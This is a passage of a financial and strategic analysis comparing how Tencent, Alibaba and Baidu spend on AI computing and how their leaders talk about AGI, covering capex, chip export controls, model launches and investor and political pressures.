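Prepayments also distort later quarters, in the other direction. A company that pays upfront for two years of computing power records the full cash outflow immediately, then charges the cost against profit month by month without paying again. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that the outflow from prepayments would shrink now that Tencent had secured long-term contracts, and might reverse in some quarters.

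Tencent can afford the higher spending. Its net debt at the end of September equalled about a fifth of one quarter's adjusted operating profit. But its shares had their worst day in almost a year after Lau announced the increase in March, and by 21 October they were nearly 40 per cent below their January high.

### Spending at the peak until 2028

Mitchell expected spending to stay around its peak through 2027 and then probably fall. Lau said the machines bought in 2026 and 2027 would still be training models and producing tokens in 2028, when the company's financial performance should improve markedly. He also expected the current high equipment prices to drop substantially that year, and said that computing efficiency in training and running models was doubling every year. Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports both executives' remarks.

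If Tencent's spending in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, and 2027 matches 2026, it will have spent about 500 billion yuan in two years, well above the minimum Alibaba pledged to spend over three years.

Lau's promise for 2028 is more likely to hold for cash flow than for profit. If Tencent spreads the cost of those 500 billion yuan over five years, depreciation on them alone would be about 25 billion yuan a quarter in 2028, roughly double its current depreciation on all property and equipment. Cash flow would recover as soon as the buying stopped, but profit would improve only if AI revenue had grown enough to cover the higher depreciation.

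The efficiency gains that Lau welcomed also have a downside. If each year's machines and methods do twice the work, customers will pay less for what the older machines can do. Baidu has already written down older assets for a similar reason. A patient company that expected prices to fall sharply in 2028 might wait to buy. Tencent is buying near the peak of prices because it thinks two years without the computing power would cost it more, which is hard to reconcile with Ma's position in 2023.

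### What the money has bought

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. It is the first Hy model that understands images, and it can operate a computer through windows and menus or by typed commands. At release it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which compares models at agent work, and first among open models worldwide, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Tencent released Hy4 flash twelve days later. Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters but activates only 12 billion at a time. It slightly outperformed the much larger preview version of Hy4 and costs 95 per cent less than Hy4. Lau said it processed over 50 trillion tokens on its first day.

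WorkBuddy, the office agent, grew out of CodeBuddy, a programming assistant, after Tencent noticed that people who could not program wanted something similar. WorkBuddy's revenue in the September quarter was more than five times that of the June quarter. By mid-November its annualized sales, based on the previous seven days, exceeded 500 million dollars, or about 3.3 billion yuan, more than twice what the video-meeting service Tencent Meeting earns.

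At 100 trillion tokens a day, WorkBuddy brings in only around 0.09 yuan, or just over one US cent, per million tokens. Many of those tokens are text that the agent rereads, which takes little computing, and many users pay nothing. At the November rate, WorkBuddy would bring in 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, while Tencent's new AI products as a group reduced its profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the September quarter.

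Cloud revenue rose 35 per cent on the year. Cloud revenue from selling access to models more than tripled in one quarter, and GPU rental grew by over 30 per cent on the year. Tencent does not publish the cloud's revenue, but an executive told staff in January that the cloud and business-services group had taken in over 37 billion yuan in 2025. If the cloud accounts for most of that, growth of 35 per cent adds at most about 13 billion a year, a small return so far on 250 billion of capex.

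Much of the computing power therefore goes to Tencent's own products, where the benefit is harder to isolate. In May, Mitchell distinguished between GPUs that improve ad targeting, which pay back quickly, and GPUs for Hunyuan, which are a longer-term bet. Advertising revenue rose 19 per cent in the September quarter, and Tencent credits AI with part of the increase. But the gross margin on advertising fell from 57 to 52 per cent, partly because of the cost of running the AI, so 6.8 billion yuan of extra revenue produced only 2.0 billion of extra gross profit.

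### Lau on the chip controls

The United States tightened its chip controls two days before Tencent reported these results. Lau told analysts that the new rules hurt every Chinese company because they reduced the advanced computing power available through renting or through building data centres abroad. He said training would suffer and the model after Hy4 might take longer to appear. In the long run, he expected Chinese suppliers to catch up and Chinese companies to depend on them.

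Mitchell was more confident about running finished models. He said domestic chips could already handle WorkBuddy and the models Tencent sells through its cloud, with far higher output than the company had expected a year earlier, and that the controls would not interfere with cloud growth. A model like Hy4 flash makes this easier because it activates few parameters for each token. Results in coming quarters will show whether he was right about growth, but outsiders will find it harder to see the delay to the next model, because Tencent has not announced a date for it.

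The controls would then affect the two halves of Tencent's AI effort differently. Tong can go on offering customers a choice of existing models on Chinese chips, but Yao needs the advanced chips to train larger models and try new approaches. He had said China does too little of that kind of exploratory research.

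## What explains the difference between the three companies

Eddie Wu surprised people who followed Chinese technology when he presented his roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, because they did not expect one from an established Chinese company. Some thought Chinese business leaders were beginning to talk about AI in a new way, while others saw it as an advertisement for cloud computing. A year later, Tencent was spending more than Alibaba despite having no roadmap, which also needs explaining.

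### How people read the roadmap

In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang described an AGI "faith gap" in China, where people in the industry constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. In Silicon Valley, she wrote, many people see technology as a force with a direction of its own, while Chinese companies treat it as a tool. Their chief executives promised to help thousands of industries and rarely spoke of surpassing humans. Wu was an unlikely exception. He is one of Alibaba's 18 founders, and he spoke in public so rarely that people called him the most mysterious of them.

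Wang thought the vision was unoriginal and sounded a lot like Silicon Valley. KrASIA noted that it resembled a Google DeepMind framework that ranks AI in six levels, the highest being "superhuman". But Wang was struck that a large Chinese company had started to tell a story about the future at all. She had just spent five weeks in China, where many of the practical products that companies prefer to talk about had not impressed her. An air conditioner with a DeepSeek label looked like any other air conditioner, and a "smart mirror" at a government-run start-up centre in Shanghai checked whether visitors had spread their sunscreen evenly. She thought such companies were using AI as a gimmick to satisfy policy directives and funding rules, so talk of applications can lack substance as much as talk of superintelligence does.

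NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to invoke AGI and ASI explicitly. That is right about ASI, but Robin Li had publicly discussed AGI in Paris 16 months earlier, if only to say that it was far away. Wu had also named AGI as Alibaba's first goal in February.

Forrester, a research company that advises businesses on technology, judged ASI "still too far away" and AGI not close either. It told businesses to match their work to suitable infrastructure, build with agents and use open models, partly because open models are easy to move. None of this advice depends on superintelligence, and using open models would make it easier for customers to leave Alibaba.

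Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9 per cent during trading on the day of the speech, to their highest level since October 2021. NBC News linked the rise to the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" on the screen behind Wu. But Wu also promised to add to the 380 billion yuan plan, and Alibaba released seven models or model families at the same conference, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the roadmap. The shares later lost much of that gain.

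### America's race to AGI and China's race to applications

The speech reached Americans who had been hearing that the United States was pursuing AGI while China focused on using AI. Helen Toner, then interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told NBC News that this account of China "is wrong". She said some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though this view was mostly found among smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek.

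Two other researchers doubted that Wu's speech was good evidence of such an interest. Irene Zhang, an editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, called his vision "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found the goal notable but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

These replies do not affect most of Toner's case, which is based on start-ups and officials and does not depend on Wu's speech. They also apply to the United States, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and OpenAI needs investors, so a commercial motive for talking about superintelligence does not make China different.

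The better evidence for a national contrast is government policy, which in China favours applications. But nationality can't explain why Wu and Li differ as much as the two countries are supposed to, because they run companies under the same government and in the same market. The difference might instead come from what each company sells, which chips it can buy, what its shareholders or Beijing want to hear, or what its leaders really believe.

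### What each company sells

A company that rents out computing power gains when customers believe demand will keep growing. If this incentive explained the difference, the companies that depend most on cloud revenue would make the boldest claims, and each company's claims would become bolder as its cloud business grew.

Cloud's share of revenue is consistent with the difference between Alibaba and Tencent, but not with Baidu's position. Cloud revenue equalled about 22 per cent of Alibaba's total in the September quarter of 2026, while Tencent's cloud and business-services group brought in about 5 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. At Baidu, AI cloud infrastructure provided 11 per cent of revenue in 2024 and 27 per cent in the September quarter of 2026, a larger share than at Alibaba, yet Li still doubts AGI and says that applications matter most.

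Baidu's accounts are now evidence against Robin Li's position, because cloud infrastructure has supplied all the recent growth in the company's AI revenue. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) describes Baidu in its headline as still working for computing power.

Li may still have a commercial reason to prefer applications. Baidu's gross margin excluding iQiyi fell from 47.3% in the September quarter of 2025 to 39.4% a year later, ifeng reported. Each extra sale of computing power needs more chips, buildings and electricity, while an extra search advertisement costs almost nothing to show. Li built Baidu on advertising, so he may want to replace it with a business that has similar margins, in which case Baidu's earlier business has influenced him more than its current one.

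Li also talks up demand for computing in the advertorial on Caixin's website. He says that customers used to need it mainly to train models but now need it equally to run them, and that agents will make running models the main source of long-term demand for AI chips. He makes this sales pitch without invoking superintelligence, and Wu could too. The cloud business therefore helps explain why Wu describes ASI as growing out of millions of agents working in five or six enormous clouds, but not why he talks about ASI at all.

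### What the leaders said and what the companies spent

If the companies' statements predicted their spending, Alibaba would have increased its capital expenditure (capex) fastest and spent the most for its size, and Baidu would have ranked last on both measures. The table gives capex in billions of yuan.

| Company | Last dated forecast of AGI or ASI | Stated goal | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
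|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | AGI first, then ASI | about 72 | about 123 | about 145 |
| Baidu | May 2024: AGI more than ten years away | Useful applications, and companies redesigned around AI | 8.1 | 12.1 | about 24.6 |
| Tencent | None | AI in its products; its chief AI scientist wants a long-term "AGI-based" organization | about 77 | about 79 | 166.2 |

Baidu's figures come from its accounts and, for the June and September quarters of 2026, from ifeng, whose figures leave out iQiyi's very small share. The Alibaba totals are sums of calendar quarters, two of which are estimates. The 2024 totals for Alibaba and Tencent are rounded sums of the quarterly amounts each company reported.

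Only the sceptic has given a date.

In 2025 the companies lined up as their leaders' words would suggest, at least at the top. Alibaba's capex rose by about 70 per cent, Baidu's by 48 per cent, and Tencent's hardly changed. In the first nine months of 2026 the order was reversed. Tencent spent 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025, Baidu about 2.4 times and Alibaba about 1.5 times. Capex between April and September 2026 came to 33 per cent of revenue at Tencent, 30 per cent at Baidu and 22 per cent at Alibaba. (Alibaba's share looks lower partly because its revenue includes goods that it sells itself at thin margins.)

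Three companies are too few to settle the question. They can be ranked in six orders, so the expected order would appear by chance in one year out of six. But the reversal within a year is hard to explain if a leader's view of AGI sets the budget.

Analysts also underestimated Tencent's spending. They expected it to spend 55.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), but it spent 81.4 billion. Tencent had been telling them about a long game since March 2023, when it was cutting costs, and Yao Shunyu used the same phrase in June 2026, when its spending was climbing to a record. The phrase was therefore little help in predicting the next quarter's budget.

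Baidu has committed more money than its capex shows. The book value of the sites and equipment it leases (its right-of-use assets) rose from 9.3 billion to 25.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, ifeng reported. Baidu did not say what it had leased. Its bank loans doubled over the same period, from about 25.8 billion to about 51 billion yuan, as its investment exceeded its cash flow from operations. Baidu was borrowing to buy computing power even though Li had the strongest doubts about AGI of the three companies' leaders.

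### Chips and export controls

Perhaps chip supply determines how much the companies spend, whatever their leaders believe. If so, the three companies' capex would fall together when chips were scarce and rise together when chips became available.

Much of the spending record fits an explanation based on chip supply. Spending was low at all three companies in the second half of 2025, when Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and Tencent could not buy what it wanted. Baidu spent only 2.0 billion yuan in the December quarter. In the June quarter of 2026, capital expenditure rose to 2.5 times the previous quarter's level at Alibaba, almost twice at Baidu and 1.7 times at Tencent. Leaders with such different opinions are unlikely to have independently chosen the same quarter to increase spending.

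A better supply of chips is one possible common cause. Agents were also using far more tokens by then, which gave all three companies more customers for computing power. Components had become more expensive, so spending in yuan is a poor measure of supply.

In the September quarter, capex fell by 25 per cent at Alibaba and 36 per cent at Baidu but rose by 54 per cent at Tencent. A shortage affecting all three companies can't explain this difference. Alibaba had warned that its purchases come in waves, and Baidu's managers said in November that its cloud business was growing mainly by using computing capacity it already had.

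The American rules of 16 November 2026 created the same new problem for all three companies. They limit GPU exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil, closing a route Chinese companies used to rent advanced chips abroad, according to coverage linked in 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Chinese companies could already buy few advanced American chips for use at home.

Wu told analysts that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and its investment plan. Alibaba has a lot to lose abroad, since its cloud operated in 29 regions worldwide by September 2025, when it announced more, including one in Brazil. Tencent kept to its plan of spending near the peak through 2027, and its managers said they were still adding capacity from Chinese suppliers, according to 郑's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). Baidu published its results on the day the rules came out and forecast that AI cloud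 infrastructure revenue would keep growing by more than 80 per cent for several quarters, though this may not take the rules into account. It expects its own Kunlun M100 chip to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

Only Alibaba, which had the most ambitious goal of the three companies, talked of cutting back. Wu's warning was about power capacity and spending. It did not delay the roadmap, which had no dates.

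Export controls might also have influenced what the companies' leaders said. Chinese chips are better at running finished models than at training new ones, so a company that can't get Nvidia's best chips has good reason to make the most of the models it already has, which is roughly what Li advised. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few months before Li began giving that advice. But Alibaba has faced the same restrictions and still chose superintelligence as its goal, so chip supply explains very little of what the leaders said, though it explains much of the timing of the three companies' spending.

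### What shareholders want to hear

If leaders spoke mainly to lift their share prices, they would make their boldest claims to investors, speak up most when their shares were weak, and change the story when investors lost interest in it.

Alibaba again provides the supporting evidence. Wu named AGI as the company's first goal on a call with stock analysts, and the shares jumped the next day. When he spoke to officials at Wuzhen, he called superintelligence "far in the future". Alibaba also sold new shares in August 2026, a month before Wu predicted that machines would one day be far more intelligent than people, and a company that raises money this way has an interest in keeping shareholders excited.

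But investors were not excited by then. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) summarizes the results released the month before Wu's speech. If Wu had been following investors' mood, he would have talked about profit margins and delivery losses, but he expanded the vision instead.

Li had more reason than anyone to change his message. On 17 November 2026 Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed at HK$70.90, a five-year low and 56 per cent below their January peak. That valued the company at about HK$194 billion (roughly 170 billion yuan), less than the 276.6 billion yuan it held in cash and investments before subtracting debts. ifeng cited a Reuters report that some investors feared Baidu's models had fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly because Ernie had gone without a major upgrade. Baidu has the chips, cloud and models to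 go with a superintelligence roadmap, so Li could have announced one to please these investors. Instead, he told business leaders in Shenzhen on 17 November that the AI bubble could become real.

Baidu does try to please shareholders in other ways. It had bought back $373 million of its shares in 2026 and planned to announce its first dividend by the end of the year. Its finance chief also promised to spend carefully and with a clear return.

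Tencent's managers have given shareholders bad news all year. The shares dropped after Lau announced higher capex in March, and adjusted net profit fell 6 per cent in the September quarter after a year of growth above 10 per cent every quarter. The managers still promised another year of peak spending. Lau's assurance that the finances will improve in 2028 is plainly meant for investors, but it requires them to wait and gives them little reason to buy now.

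Investors therefore seem to affect how leaders present their plans. The best example is Wu's choice to make his first AGI announcement on a call with analysts. But investors' influence doesn't explain why Li, whose company has a much weaker share price, refuses to present his plans the same way.

### What Beijing wants to hear

Chinese founders have learned to be careful in public. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticized the country's financial regulation shortly before Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, was due to hold what would have been the largest share offering in history. The authorities stopped the sale. In 2021 they began a campaign against the "disorderly expansion of capital". They also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi after it listed in New York and fined it 1.2 billion dollars. Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, got into trouble over a Tang-dynasty poem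 that some readers took as a criticism of the state. Wang writes that many founders were then afraid of saying the wrong thing and that Alibaba stopped describing grand visions.

The government has also made clear that it wants AI widely adopted. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan, quoted by Wang, observes that the document "doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes" and pays relatively little attention to the most advanced models. The plan aims to use roughly today's AI to reach the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals.

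Politics does not decide what the companies' leaders say. If it did, Alibaba would be the most cautious of the three, since it had suffered most, and all of them would have talked about applications after the August 2025 plan. But Alibaba's Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence about a month after the plan came out.

Politics helps explain the timing of Alibaba's change. Wu called AGI the first goal three days after Jack Ma attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February 2025, when it looked safe to be ambitious again. Wang gives more weight to the success of DeepSeek, which persuaded many Chinese that their technology could lead the world. The two events were only weeks apart, so nobody can say which mattered more. Baidu and Tencent had the same opportunity but did not take it.

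Wu also adapts his speeches to official occasions. He opened his Wuzhen speech with the State Council's plan, and the second stage of his roadmap, in which agents spread through factories, hospitals and offices, is close to the aims of AI Plus. He can sincerely support the policy while also pursuing goals beyond it. AI Plus does not mention superintelligence as a goal, but that does not amount to forbidding it, and Toner says that parts of the government are interested.

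Li's views match the AI Plus plan almost perfectly, and he wrote about them in People's Daily. But in November 2023, almost two years before the plan, he had already asked the government to support companies that use AI instead of those that build yet another model. The plan included much of what he had wanted, so his speeches are poor evidence that he was following Beijing.

Tencent's leaders don't sound afraid to speak. Pony Ma has openly criticized both his competitors and his own company's work on AI. Those criticisms weren't politically dangerous, though, and he has never said anything about superintelligence that could put him at political risk.

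### What the leaders believe

The simplest explanation is that the three companies' leaders disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. If a leader believes what he says, we would expect him to repeat it to different audiences, keep saying it when it hurts him, and fund research that matches it.

Li does well on all three counts. He has preferred applications since 2023, in speeches to developers, foreign executives, officials and his own staff, and he has kept to that view while Baidu's share price fell and its revenue came to depend on selling computing power. Baidu's research spending also fits this view. It fell by 8 per cent in 2025, to 20.4 billion yuan, while capex rose by almost half. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Baidu, research spending fell by another 4 per cent and capex doubled. These figures cover all research, including self-driving, and AI tools may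 have let Baidu do the same work with fewer people, but they still don't look like those of a company racing to build the best model.

Baidu's managers say they invest only in foundation model abilities that matter to the main businesses or earn money, and don't try to cover every general benchmark, according to DoNews. One recent Ernie model began as an engine for Baidu's search, which needs tools and very fast answers. Another specializes in facial expressions for video makers.

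Wu has repeated his belief in AGI to analysts, developers and officials, though he makes ASI sound closer to some audiences than to others. His interest began before investors rewarded it. A year before the roadmap, he said that generative AI's greatest potential was in taking over the digital world and changing the physical one, rather than in a new super app or two. He has backed this view with money. The loss at Alibaba's AI laboratories and applications tripled in the year to September 2026, and in the September quarter it was more than twice their revenue of 4.4 billion yuan, 饶 reported. Some of that loss comes from answering Qwen users' questions, a cost that an executive who cared only about applications might also accept.

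Wu and Li may disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Wu's bar for AGI is much lower than the one Li had in mind in 2025, so a system could meet Wu's definition and Li could still be right that AGI was not in sight. Neither has given a technical argument that would settle how quickly models will improve.

Wu and Li do disagree about who will make money from AI. Wu expects the companies that build data centres first to earn it from tokens, while Li expects most of the money to go eventually to whoever sells the applications. Either view is compatible with expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2060. This disagreement explains more of the difference between Alibaba and Baidu than their AGI forecasts do, and it has more to do with the companies' everyday decisions.

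Yao and Tong talk about AGI so differently that Tencent has no single belief to compare with those of Alibaba and Baidu. Between 2023 and 2026, the leaders went from thinking that being late would do little harm to thinking it would threaten their company's survival.

Tencent's plans for Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, may explain why it can spend so much without a theory of AGI. 郑 reports that managers want to offer it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, and expect this to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in 2026, because Xiaowei runs on a small specialized model. They think it could realistically add 10 or 20 per cent to the revenue of WeChat's businesses, which take in several hundred billion yuan a year. Lau would give the project about 18 months. If WeChat's revenue were 400 billion yuan, the gain would be 40 to 80 billion a year, before costs. Tencent is on course to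 spend about 250 billion yuan on capex in 2026 alone, so even a successful Xiaowei would need several years to pay for it, and the rest would have to come from WorkBuddy, the cloud, advertising and games.
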